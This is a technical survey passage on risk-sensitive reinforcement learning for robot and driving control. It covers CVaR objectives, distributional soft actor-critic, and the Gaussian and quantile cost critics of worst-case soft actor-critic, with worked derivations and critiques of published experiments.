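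Tang and colleagues' method did very well on the left turn. On the merge, the most cautious policies avoided collisions mainly by not merging. The paper says the method kept the success rate high, which is true of the left turn but not of the merge at small α.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a completed merge is worth 30, a collision costs 50 and waiting earns 0, and let $p$ be the probability that an attempt ends in a collision. If $p$ is below α, the CVaR of an attempt is

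$$\frac{30(\alpha - p) - 50p}{\alpha},$$

which is better than waiting only when $p < 0.375\,\alpha$. An agent that maximises the mean will accept a collision risk of up to 37.5%. At α = 0.1 it will accept up to 3.75%, and at α = 0.02 only 0.75%. Few gaps in unfamiliar, crowded traffic will look that safe, so a correctly trained agent may well refuse to go.

Tang and colleagues first tried raising the collision penalty, for example to 1,000. They dropped this approach because the resulting policies were too conservative and often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. But in the calculation above, an agent that maximises the mean with a penalty of 770 stops attempting merges at a collision risk of 3.75%, the same threshold as the agent with α = 0.1 and a penalty of 50. For a single decision to go or wait, lowering α has the same effect as raising the penalty. The practical advantage of α is that the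 user can change it after training.

The α = 1 policy is also a poor risk-neutral baseline. It has the same objective as DDPG and should match it, but it collided in 15% of left turns even in the training traffic, where DDPG had no collisions. The shared network seems to have learned badly near α = 1, which exaggerates the benefit of lowering α. DDPG and D4PG are fairer baselines. D4PG, which is not risk-averse, had far fewer collisions than DDPG on the left turn, so part of the safety there may come from learning a distribution of returns. But D4PG collided more often than DDPG on the merge.

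Tang and colleagues also tested the trained policies in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, without further training. On the left turn, collisions fell from 42% at α = 1 to 24% at α = 0.5 and to none at α = 0.2, where the policy completed every turn. On the merge, collisions fell from 24% at α = 1 to 2% at α = 0.2. The α = 0.2 policy completed 83% of merges, so moderate risk aversion did not stop the car from merging there.

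### Two algorithms called DSAC

Two groups published an algorithm called distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC) in 2020, and only one of them was interested in risk.

Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, wanted better average performance. Their critic outputs a Gaussian with mean $Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, but the actor maximises only the mean, plus the usual entropy bonus. The distribution helps by changing how fast the mean moves. An ordinary critic with target $y$ takes a step proportional to $y - Q$, while fitting a Gaussian gives

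$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{y - Q_\theta(s,a)}{\sigma(s,a)^2}\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a),$$

with $\theta$ the critic's parameters and $\eta$ the learning rate. Where $\sigma$ is 3, the step is a ninth as large. Smaller steps in noisy states pass on less of the critic's overestimation. The same formula would enlarge the error where $\sigma$ is below 1, so Duan and colleagues don't let $\sigma$ fall below that value.

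This allowed them to use one critic, where soft actor-critic takes the lower of two critics' estimates. They trained each algorithm five times on each of five simulated tasks, four of them locomotion, and DSAC matched or beat every other algorithm on final return. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, its return was 20.0% higher than soft actor-critic's. DSAC also beat versions of soft actor-critic that differed only in how they trained the critic, which is good evidence that the improvement came from learning the distribution. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (Duan, 2023) presents a later version, which still aims at accurate value estimates.

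These results complicate any test of a risk-sensitive method. If a distributional critic can raise the average return by itself, beating plain soft actor-critic doesn't show that risk aversion helped. The right comparison is with the same distributional critic at α = 1.

A critic tuned for this purpose would also be a doubtful basis for CVaR. According to Duan and colleagues' analysis, $\sigma$ grows with the network's random errors as well as with the randomness of the task, so it mixes some epistemic uncertainty into what should be an aleatoric measure. $\sigma$ also has a minimum of 1, so even a perfectly predictable return appears to have some spread.

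Ma, Xia and colleagues (2020) designed the other DSAC for risk-sensitive policies. Its critics predict a set of quantiles of the return instead of a mean and a variance. As *OVD-Explorer* (2023) describes it, the algorithm keeps two critics and builds its target from the lower of their predictions at each quantile. A plain average of the quantiles gives the usual risk-neutral actor. For a risk-sensitive actor, a distortion function changes the weights in that average, much as in the spectral risk measures above, which include CVaR.

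*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) calls this method's results in several simulated environments promising, but notes that each training run produces a policy for only one risk setting. The paper's own algorithm learns a wide range of settings at once, so the user can change the risk level without retraining, as with Worst Cases Policy Gradients.

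### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Urpí et al., 2021) introduces a risk-averse actor-critic that learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and never acts during training. This offline approach is attractive when trial and error would be dangerous, which is also when people are most likely to want risk aversion.

Offline training makes the critic's mistakes harder to correct. In online training, an agent that overrates an action will try it and can use the result to correct the estimate. An offline agent can't collect that new data, so the mistake stays in the critic and the actor learns to choose the overrated action. A CVaR objective alone does not prevent this, because the predicted spread of returns can also be wrong. An offline method therefore also needs a way to discourage actions that the data don't support.

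### When the reward leaves out the harm

Making the reward more predictable does not necessarily make the robot safer. In StaticEnv, the simple navigation task described earlier, the robot loses no reward by crossing the hazard, and going around it only delays the reward. An agent that learns only from this reward will therefore keep crossing the hazard, however small α is.

A risk-averse agent can also be cautious when there is no physical danger. Tang and colleagues illustrate their objective with a toy problem in which a car chooses between a fast lane and a slow lane. The fast lane has a higher average reward but a wider spread, and at small α the best policy is to stay in the slow lane. The model contains no collisions, so the agent avoids only the variability of the reward.

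To make such an agent avoid harm, the designer has to subtract a penalty from the reward, and so must again choose its weight. Even with a sensible weight, the worst returns may not be the harmful ones. Suppose a robot normally earns a return of 20 per episode. In 10% of episodes, something blocks the goal, and the robot earns 0 without harming anything. In another 10%, it reaches the goal but does damage with a penalty of 10, for a return of 10. The worst tenth of returns all come from blocked episodes, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0, and it would still be 0 if the robot stopped doing damage. With a separate cost for damage, the CVaR of that cost at the same α is 10, and it falls to 0 when the damage stops.

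Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, also argue that penalties inside a single objective are hard to tune, especially when a task has several kinds of risk. Their method records safety violations separately but does not train a second critic for them. Instead, it adds a CVaR term to the loss of a critic that learns quantiles of the task objective:

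$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{quantile}} + w\,\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) - c_{\max}\big)^2.$$

Here $C$ is the violation cost in stored experience, $c_{\max}$ is a threshold and $w$ is a fixed weight, set to 0.1 in the experiments. The method chooses from a finite list of actions, so it isn't a continuous-control algorithm, although its test task uses a wheeled robot from Safety-Gymnasium.

Over 100 test episodes, the robot reached 448 goals with the CVaR term, 329 with a similar term based on the mean, and 239 with neither. The average violation cost was 0.05 both with the CVaR term and without any safety term. The CVaR term therefore improved the trade-off, with nearly twice as many goals for the same violation cost, but it didn't reduce harm. It is unclear how the term produced this gain. In the printed loss, it depends only on stored costs and not on the critic's weights, so it has no gradient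 that could change what the critic learns. The reported results for α = 0.1 and α = 0.05 are identical in every column.

### Tasks without a clean cost signal

The best argument for reward-based methods is that many tasks have no separate cost. In the portfolio problem for which Rockafellar and Uryasev developed their formula, the harm is losing money and the benefit is making it. Separating the two would be artificial, and an investor who cares about the worst tenth of outcomes can apply CVaR to the total. Similarly, if a fall ends the episode for a walking robot, the reward already accounts for the harm, because the robot loses everything it would have earned afterwards. In such tasks, the designer has to choose α but doesn't need a cost function or a cost limit.

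This reply is weaker for driving. Tang and colleagues' simulator already had to detect collisions to subtract 50 for each one, so it could have reported each as a cost of 1 instead. A designer could then have limited collisions directly, without deciding how many seconds of waiting one collision is worth.

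## The Gaussian cost critic of the first worst-case soft actor-critic

WCSAC keeps harm in a separate cost and applies CVaR to that cost alone, while the actor still maximises the ordinary average of the reward. The 2021 version by Yang and colleagues starts from SAC-Lagrangian and replaces its cost critic. The old critic predicts the expected discounted cost return of an action. The new one predicts a Gaussian distribution for it:

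$$Z_c(s,a) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(Q_c(s,a),\, V_c(s,a)\big).$$

A Gaussian has only two parameters, so the algorithm needs one new prediction, the variance $V_c$. The Gaussian approximation comes from Worst Cases Policy Gradients, which applies it to the reward return.

### Recursions for the mean and the variance

Both predictions follow from the distributional Bellman equation, in which $Z_c(s,a)$ has the same distribution as $c + \gamma Z_c(s',a')$. Write $Q'$ and $V'$ for the mean and variance at the next state and action. Taking the expectation gives the familiar equation for the mean:

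$$Q_c = c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q'].$$

The variance is the expected square minus the square of the mean. Since the expected square of any random quantity is its variance plus its squared mean, squaring $c + \gamma Z_c(s',a')$ and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_c^2] = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[V' + Q'^2].$$

Subtracting $Q_c^2$ produces the recursion in the paper:

$$V_c = c^2 - Q_c^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[V'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[Q'^2].$$

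Replacing $Q_c$ with $c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q']$ makes most of this cancel:

$$V_c = \gamma^2\big(\mathbb{E}[V'] + \mathrm{Var}(Q')\big).$$

The variance in future cost comes partly from uncertainty that will remain after the next step and partly from not knowing which next state the robot will reach. The immediate cost adds no variance because the state and action determine it.

For example, suppose a robot is about to turn a blind corner. With probability 0.9, the way is clear and it incurs no further cost. Otherwise, it incurs a further cost of 40. Without discounting, the expected cost $Q_c$ is 4 and the variance $V_c$ is $0.1 \times 40^2 - 4^2 = 144$, so the standard deviation is 12.

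These recursions give the correct mean and variance for any cost distribution. The Gaussian assumption introduces error only later, when the algorithm computes CVaR from them.

### Fitting the two networks

One network predicts the mean and a separate one predicts the variance. Yang and colleagues justify the split by arguing that each network can be smaller than a joint one, so the total number of parameters need not grow. They add that the split makes the comparison with SAC-Lagrangian easier, because removing the variance network leaves the ordinary cost critic.

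To train them, the algorithm needs a distance between the predicted Gaussian and the target Gaussian. It uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile. The quantile of a Gaussian at level $u$ is $Q + \sqrt{V}\,\Phi^{-1}(u)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The squared distance is therefore

$$\int_0^1 \Big[(Q_1 - Q_2) + \big(\sqrt{V_1} - \sqrt{V_2}\big)\Phi^{-1}(u)\Big]^2 du = (Q_1-Q_2)^2 + \big(\sqrt{V_1}-\sqrt{V_2}\big)^2,$$

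because a standard normal variable has mean 0 and variance 1. The paper prints a longer matrix formula with a trace in it, which reduces to this when the cost is a single number.

The mean network minimises $(Q_1-Q_2)^2$, as in SAC-Lagrangian, and the variance network minimises $(\sqrt{V_1}-\sqrt{V_2})^2$. The predicted variance doesn't affect how the mean network learns from a given batch, unlike in the DSAC of Duan and colleagues, where the predicted spread changes the size of every step in the mean. So if WCSAC does better than SAC-Lagrangian, it can't be because learning a distribution directly improved the estimate of the average cost.

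The variance loss has a weakness when its target comes from a single stored transition. The recursion averages over possible next states, but a transition in the replay buffer contains only one. The mean network is unaffected, because minimising a squared error against noisy targets recovers their average. The variance loss, however, uses the squared difference between square roots, so the square root of the network's output converges to the average square root of the targets, which is lower than the square root of their average.

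At the blind corner, nine targets in ten are $0 - 4^2 = -16$. If the implementation raises these to 0, because a variance cannot be negative, their roots are also 0. The tenth target is $40^2 - 4^2 = 1584$, with a root of about 39.8. The average root is then about 4, so a network that minimised this loss perfectly would predict a standard deviation of about 4 instead of the true 12. A plain squared error on the variance, with the negative targets left in, would give the correct variance, $0.9 \times (-16) + 0.1 \times 1584 = 144$. The printed loss therefore makes the critic underestimate the risk of rare accidents, apart from any error caused by the assumed shape of the distribution.

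### From variance to tail cost

For a standard normal variable, the average of the worst share α is the integral of $x\phi(x)$ over the tail, divided by α, where $\phi$ is the density. Since the derivative of $\phi(x)$ is $-x\phi(x)$, the integral is just $\phi$ at the point where the tail begins. By symmetry, that equals $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))$. Scaling by the standard deviation and adding the mean gives the risk estimate in WCSAC:

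$$\Gamma(s,a,\alpha) = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_c(s,a)}.$$

The coefficient of the standard deviation is about 0.20 at α = 0.9, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. At α = 1 it is 0, so WCSAC becomes SAC-Lagrangian. Yang and colleagues take most of the construction from a paper by Tang and colleagues, which gives this coefficient incorrectly, but they give it correctly themselves.

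With this estimate, the algorithm can distinguish an action that always costs 4 from one that costs 40 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. SAC-Lagrangian rates both at 4. With the correct variance, WCSAC at α = 0.1 rates the steady action at 4 and the erratic one at $4 + 1.75 \times 12$, or about 25. This is much too low, since the erratic action's true CVaR is 40, but it still ranks the two actions correctly.

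### One training iteration

The algorithm trains an actor, two reward critics, a mean-cost network and a variance network. It also keeps a slowly updated copy of each of the four critic networks. An iteration begins with the robot acting. The current policy picks an action, and the replay buffer stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state. The algorithm then draws a batch from the buffer and does the following:

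1. It computes Γ from the current mean and variance predictions.
2. It updates both reward critics as soft actor-critic does.
3. It moves the mean-cost and variance networks towards their targets.
4. It updates the actor, using Γ in place of the expected cost.
5. It adjusts the entropy weight β and the safety multiplier λ.
6. It moves the slow copies a small way towards the current networks.

For example, suppose a transition has a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99. The slow copies predict a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 at the next state, and the networks being trained predict a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 4 at the current state. The target for the mean is $1 + 0.99 \times 2 = 2.98$, and the target for the variance is $2.98^2 - 2.5^2 + 0.99^2 \times 4$, or about 6.55. Both targets are higher than the current predictions, so training should raise both predictions.

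For the actor, Yang and colleagues begin with an ideal policy whose probabilities are proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,\Gamma(s,a,\alpha)}{\beta}\right).$$

A neural network with a limited form of output can't usually match this exactly, so the algorithm minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the network's policy to the ideal one. Written out, the divergence contains a normalising constant that doesn't depend on the network's parameters. Dropping it and multiplying by β leaves

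$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\beta\log\pi(a\mid s) - Q_r(s,a) + \lambda\,\Gamma(s,a,\alpha)\big].$$

In the earlier example, a robot can cut across a hazard, with predicted return 10 and cost 4, or go around it, with predicted return 8 and cost 1. Under SAC-Lagrangian, it takes the detour once λ exceeds 2/3. If the standard deviation of the cost is 4 for the short cut and 1 for the detour, then at α = 0.1, Γ is about 11 for the short cut and 2.8 for the detour. With Γ in place of the predicted cost, the robot takes the detour once λ exceeds about 0.24.

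The multiplier follows the same rule as before, again with Γ in place of the expected cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Gamma(s,a,\alpha) - d\big].$$

The conversion given earlier turns a limit of 15 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode into a discounted limit of about 1.5. In the transition above, Γ at α = 0.1 is $2.5 + 1.75 \times 2 = 6.0$, so this sample raises λ by $4.5\eta$. SAC-Lagrangian would compare 2.5 with 1.5 and raise λ by only $1.0\eta$.

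The paper calls a policy safe only if Γ is within the limit at every step, but this update uses a single multiplier for all states, which responds to the batch average. Γ can therefore stay above the limit in dangerous states if it is low enough elsewhere. The update also depends on the critic's estimate. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) criticises WCSAC because the penalty is too small when the critic underestimates the tail early in training.

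### How wrong a Gaussian can be

The 90/10 policy has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the others, so its cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The table compares the true CVaR of this cost with the value given by the Gaussian formula, assuming that the critic has learned the mean and standard deviation perfectly.

| Risk level α | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
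| 0.9 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 63 |

At α = 0.1 the estimate is far too low, and with a limit of 70 the algorithm would accept a policy it should reject. At α = 0.5 and 0.9 the estimate is too high, which would make the policy give up reward unnecessarily. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation puts 37% of its probability on negative costs, which are impossible here, and too little near 100.

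The direction of the error also depends on how common accidents are. If an episode has a cost of 100 with an accident and 0 without one, the formula at α = 0.1 underestimates CVaR when accidents occur in about 4% to 24% of episodes and overestimates it outside that range. With accidents in 1% of episodes, the true CVaR is 10 and the estimate is about 18. With accidents in 30%, the estimate is 110, which is above the maximum possible cost of 100.

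There is a limit to how far the estimate can fall short. Let $m$ be the mean cost, and suppose the worst share α averages $m + x$. The remaining episodes must then average $m - x\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ to keep the mean at $m$. The gap between the two groups alone contributes $x^2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ to the variance, so for any distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le m + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\sigma.$$

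At α = 0.1 the coefficient in this bound is 3, and the 90/10 policy reaches the bound exactly, since $10 + 3 \times 30 = 100$. This makes it the worst case for the Gaussian formula at that level. A designer who cared only about safety could use 3 instead of 1.75, which would cover every shape of distribution as long as the mean and variance were right. The policy would then be needlessly cautious whenever the costs were close to Gaussian.

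The formula is also not coherent, unlike true CVaR, because it adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. At α = 0.1 it gives about 13.8 for the earlier policy that costs 10 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest, but only 10 for the policy that costs 10 in every episode.

The Gaussian assumption is more reasonable than the 90/10 example suggests. A total cost made up of many small, roughly independent amounts is close to Gaussian. The critic also predicts a separate Gaussian for each state and action. If the 90 zero-cost episodes and the 10 costly ones start in visibly different places, the critic can correctly predict a cost of about 0 for the former and about 100 for the latter, each with a small variance. The assumption fails when the same state and action can lead to either outcome, as at the blind corner.

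In their 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues warn that their Gaussian critic may underestimate the cost. However, some tasks may not need an accurate estimate of the tail. On two speed-limited running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, Tetteh and Fleming learned policies that were safe in the tail with a version of their method that penalised only the mean cost.

### The StaticEnv experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the 2021 algorithm mainly on StaticEnv, the map with one fixed hazard and one fixed goal. They subtracted 0.2 from the reward at every step to encourage speed, and set the limit at an undiscounted cost of 15 per episode. They trained each algorithm for 3 million steps with each of three random seeds, then ran each of the three policies 100 times and pooled the 300 test runs. The comparison included plain soft actor-critic (SAC), which ignores cost, and Constrained Policy Optimization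 (CPO), which is on-policy. All figures below are undiscounted.

| Method | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.9 | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.97 | 21.7 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 18.1 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
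| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 14.3 |
| Random actions | −20.10 | 49.1 | 54.5 | 98.1 | 431.6 |

Each version of WCSAC met the limit at its own risk level, but only the version with α = 0.1 kept the average of the worst 10% of runs below 15. SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on the mean, but its worst runs were nearly ten times over the limit. As expected, the recorded paths show plain SAC driving straight through the hazard, SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC at α = 0.9 cutting across part of it, and WCSAC at α = 0.1 staying well away.

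The loss of return at α = 0.1 looks modest in this task. The most cautious WCSAC scores 1.4 points lower than SAC, on a scale where random actions score −20.1. Because each step subtracts 0.2, the 1.4-point difference equals the penalty for seven extra steps.

In a second task, DynamicEnv, the goal and several hazards moved to new places in every episode. In both tasks, every algorithm learned to reach the goal, and all the constrained methods except CPO ended training within the limit. Versions of WCSAC with a smaller α broke the limit less during training. The published test results after training cover only StaticEnv.

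### Tail and mean fell together

The drop in CVaR from 141.8 to 14.3 is not clearly a success for tail-based control, because the mean fell by about the same factor, from 14.3 to 1.4. In both policies the CVaR is about ten times the mean, so the worst tenth of runs contains practically all the cost. WCSAC reduced cost overall without making its distribution less lopsided.

For a policy like this, a CVaR limit of 15 at α = 0.1 amounts to a mean limit of 1.5. An ordinary SAC-Lagrangian with that lower limit might have done just as well, but the experiment did not include one.

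SAC-Lagrangian's tail looks odd compared with those of SAC and CPO. Plain SAC ignored the hazard, yet the worst tenth of its runs had an average cost of 56.5, less than half of SAC-Lagrangian's 141.8. Nearly all of SAC's cost came from the worst half of its runs, which averaged about 43 each. This is consistent with a robot that crosses the hazard whenever it lies on the way. CPO, like SAC-Lagrangian, limits only the mean, and its worst tenth averaged 58.3, although its mean cost slightly exceeded the limit. Limiting only the mean does not have to produce a tail like SAC-Lagrangian's.

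A likely cause is that the robot occasionally entered the hazard and could not get out, which Yang and colleagues saw early in training. A test run can last 1,000 steps and so can have a cost of up to 1,000. SAC-Lagrangian's 300 test runs had a total cost of about 4,290, which five runs could account for, and those five could all have come from one of the three trained policies. The paper gives this explanation some support, reporting that SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC at α = 0.9 exceeded the limit about equally often but that extreme costs were much rarer with WCSAC.

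### The puzzle at α = 0.9

WCSAC at α = 0.9 is nearly risk-neutral, yet it achieved twice the return of SAC-Lagrangian with less than a third of the mean cost. CVaR at that level can't easily explain these gains. All the cost fell in the worst 90% of runs, so a limit of 15 on CVaR at α = 0.9 was equivalent to a limit of 13.5 on the mean. That is slightly stricter than SAC-Lagrangian's limit, and a stricter limit can only lower the best achievable return.

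SAC-Lagrangian also did not find the best policy that its own limit allowed. The policies from WCSAC at α = 0.9 earned more reward with a mean cost of 4.2, well within SAC-Lagrangian's limit. WCSAC at α = 0.5 had the same problem. The α = 0.9 policies had a CVaR of 8.4 at α = 0.5, within the limit of 15, and earned 0.56, compared with 0.19 for the α = 0.5 version. At least part of the difference between the rows of the table therefore comes from how well training went, not from what each method was designed to achieve.

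Getting stuck would explain why return and cost improved together. A robot trapped in the hazard incurs a cost of 1 and loses 0.2 of reward at every step, so a policy that avoids getting stuck has a higher return and a lower cost.

The Gaussian formula's error may have helped WCSAC avoid it. By the bound above, a policy with SAC-Lagrangian's mean and tail has a standard deviation of at least 42. At α = 0.9, the formula would give such a policy a CVaR of at least 22, although the true value is 15.9. A few very long episodes raise the variance greatly, so the algorithm would penalise them even at a risk level meant to be almost neutral. This explanation is uncertain because the critic works with discounted costs from each state and may have learned the variance badly.

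The other possible explanation is chance, since with only three seeds a few runs could change the result. When Yang and colleagues repeated StaticEnv for the 2022 paper, with ten seeds and a cost limit of 8, the oddity did not recur. The risk-neutral version earned 0.75 at a mean cost of 8.04, and the version with α = 0.5 earned 0.66 at a mean cost of 6.16.

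## Quantile cost critics

A Gaussian critic can misestimate the worst outcomes even when its mean and variance are correct, because it assumes a shape for the distribution. The 2022 version of WCSAC by Yang and colleagues avoids this assumption by using a cost critic that learns the quantiles of the discounted cost return directly. The algorithm then averages the highest quantiles to estimate CVaR. The actor, the reward critics and the update rule for the safety multiplier λ are unchanged.

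### Learning a quantile from samples

Quantile regression finds a quantile by minimising a lopsided loss. For a guess $q$, an observed cost $z$ and a quantile fraction $u$ between 0 and 1 (most papers write τ for $u$), the pinball loss is

$$\rho_u(z-q) = \begin{cases} u\,(z-q) & \text{if } z \ge q,\\ (1-u)\,(q-z) & \text{if } z < q. \end{cases}$$

At $u = 0.9$, a guess that is 1 too low has a loss of 0.9, while a guess that is 1 too high has a loss of only 0.1. The best guess therefore lies high in the distribution. For a continuous cost, raising $q$ slightly changes the expected loss at the rate $(1-u)P(C<q) - u\,P(C>q)$. This is zero when $P(C<q) = u$, so the minimum is at the $u$-quantile. (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, print the correct formula but swap the two weights in their text.)

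With learning rate η, the update raises the guess by $\eta u$ when the sample is above it and lowers it by $\eta(1-u)$ when the sample is below. At the blind corner from the previous section, the robot incurs a cost of 40 with probability 0.1 and no cost otherwise. For $u = 0.95$, a guess between 0 and 40 changes by an average of $\eta(0.1 \times 0.95 - 0.9 \times 0.05) = 0.05\eta$ per update, so it rises to 40, the correct quantile. For $u = 0.85$, the average change is $\eta(0.1 \times 0.85 - 0.9 \times 0.15) = -0.05\eta$, so the guess falls to 0, which is also correct.

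The pinball loss is closely related to the minimisation formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. For $u = 1-\alpha$, a little algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho_{1-\alpha}(C-q)] = \alpha\left( q + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(C-q)_+] - \mathbb{E}[C] \right).$$

Apart from the factor α and the mean, which doesn't depend on $q$, this is the expression whose minimum is CVaR.

Each update above used one observed cost, yet the updates were correct on average. The Gaussian critic's variance loss, which comes from the Wasserstein distance, lacks this property, so it underestimates the spread at the blind corner. Dabney and colleagues prove more generally that minimising the Wasserstein distance to samples can give a different answer from minimising the distance to the true distribution. They adopted quantile regression because its gradients are unbiased.

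### One network for every quantile

The algorithm in their 2017 paper predicts quantiles only at fixed fractions. In its main tests, on Atari games, it predicted 200 quantiles for each action, the highest at a fraction of 0.9975. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made the fraction $u$ an input instead, so that one network can produce any quantile. Their network computes 64 cosines, $\cos(\pi i u)$ for $i$ from 0 to 63, passes them through a small layer, and multiplies the result, element by element, with the features it has extracted from the state. The remaining layers then output the $u$-quantile of the return for each available action.

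Yang and colleagues' new version of WCSAC, called WCSAC-IQN, uses an implicit quantile network for cost. Because the actions are continuous, the network takes the action as an input along with the state and the fraction $u$, and it outputs a single cost quantile $C_u(s,a)$. Yang and colleagues also considered a design in which a second network proposes the fractions, but they chose the simpler one because it had performed better and been easier to tune in earlier experiments.

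Feeding the network a random $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, amounts to drawing a random cost from the predicted distribution. Training relies on this. For each stored transition, the algorithm samples a next action $a'$ from the current policy, then draws $N$ fractions $u_i$ for the current state and $N'$ fractions $u'_j$ for the next one. Every pair gives a temporal-difference error, the gap between a target and a prediction:

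$$\delta_{ij} = c + \gamma\, C_{u'_j}(s',a') - C_{u_i}(s,a).$$

The loss applies the pinball function for $u_i$ to each error, averages over the $N'$ targets and sums over the $N$ predictions. As with the other critics, a slowly updated copy of the network supplies the values at the next state.

Suppose a transition has a cost of 1, γ is 0.99, and the two draws at the next state give costs of 0 and 10. The targets are then 1 and 10.9. The critic currently predicts 2 for the median and 6 for the 0.9-quantile. The table gives the steps in units of η.

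| Prediction | Step from target 1 | Step from target 10.9 | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, now 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9-quantile, now 6 | −0.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

The median already has one target on each side and stays put, while the 0.9-quantile rises.

More draws require more computation. Dabney and colleagues tried values of $N$ and $N'$ from 1 to 64 on six Atari games. Larger values sped up early learning, but setting both to 8 was enough to get most of the long-run benefit.

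This design does not guarantee that the predicted 0.95-quantile is at least as high as the predicted 0.9-quantile. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions later variants that enforce this order, and others that learn a second family of statistics alongside the quantiles. COX-Q, an exploration method covered later, uses truncated quantile critics.

### CVaR as an average of sampled quantiles

To estimate CVaR at risk level α, WCSAC-IQN draws $K$ fractions $\tilde u_k$ uniformly between $1-\alpha$ and 1 and averages the critic's outputs:

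$$\Gamma(s,a,\alpha) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_{\tilde u_k}(s,a), \qquad \tilde u_k \sim U([1-\alpha,\,1]).$$

At the blind corner, a perfect critic outputs 0 for fractions up to 0.9 and 40 above that. At α = 0.1, every sampled fraction is above 0.9, so the estimate equals the true CVaR of 40. The Gaussian formula gives about 25, even with the correct variance. At α = 0.5, the true CVaR is 8. If the algorithm draws the fractions 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, the critic outputs 0, 0, 0 and 40, and the estimate is their mean, 10. Estimates at this α are correct on average, but their standard deviation is about 2.8 for $K = 32$. Averaging over a batch of transitions reduces this noise.

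Because it averages quantiles, this calculation also handles tied costs correctly, unlike the simpler formula that the 2022 paper gives as its definition of CVaR.

The algorithm uses only the top fractions to estimate CVaR, but it trains the critic on fractions drawn from the whole range, because an ordinary outcome in one state can be a rare one in the state before it. Suppose a robot turns a corner and, as rarely happens, finds the way blocked. A cost of 40 is normal from there, and the critic has to estimate that normal cost correctly to learn the tail of the cost distribution before the turn.

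Dabney and colleagues had used the same method for rewards in 2018, sampling quantile fractions from the bottom of the range. In tests on six Atari games, choosing actions by CVaR at α = 0.1 clearly raised the average score in two games and lowered it somewhat in two others. They could not explain why risk aversion had raised average scores, but suggested that a cautious player may stay alive longer.

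### Errors from the Huber loss

The slope of the pinball loss doesn't shrink as a prediction approaches its target. Dabney and colleagues suspected that this would hamper neural networks, so they also tried a smoothed version built on the Huber loss:

$$\rho_u^{\kappa}(\delta) = \begin{cases} w\,\delta^2/(2\kappa) & \text{if } |\delta| \le \kappa,\\ w\,(|\delta| - \kappa/2) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

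where $w$ is $u$ for positive errors and $1-u$ for negative ones. (This is the form in later papers, which divide by κ.) Errors smaller than the threshold κ have a quadratic loss, and larger errors have nearly the pinball loss. On 57 Atari games, the median score rose from 199% of human level without smoothing to 211% with κ = 1. Yang and colleagues also use κ = 1 in their robot experiments.

However, the value that minimises the smoothed loss is no longer a quantile. If all the errors are within κ, it is an expectile, which generalises the mean much as quantiles generalise the median. How much this matters depends on the size of the costs, as estimates for a cost that occurs with probability 0.1 show. These estimates assume that κ = 1 and that the critic minimises the loss perfectly.

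| Size of the rare cost | True CVaR at 0.1 | Estimate | True mean | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 39.5 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The critic's error is negligible for the large cost, but it underestimates the small cost's tail by 30% and overestimates its mean by more than 80%. Small values are common in this setting because of discounting. The usual limit is only about 2.5 after discounting, so a threshold of 1 is not small relative to it.

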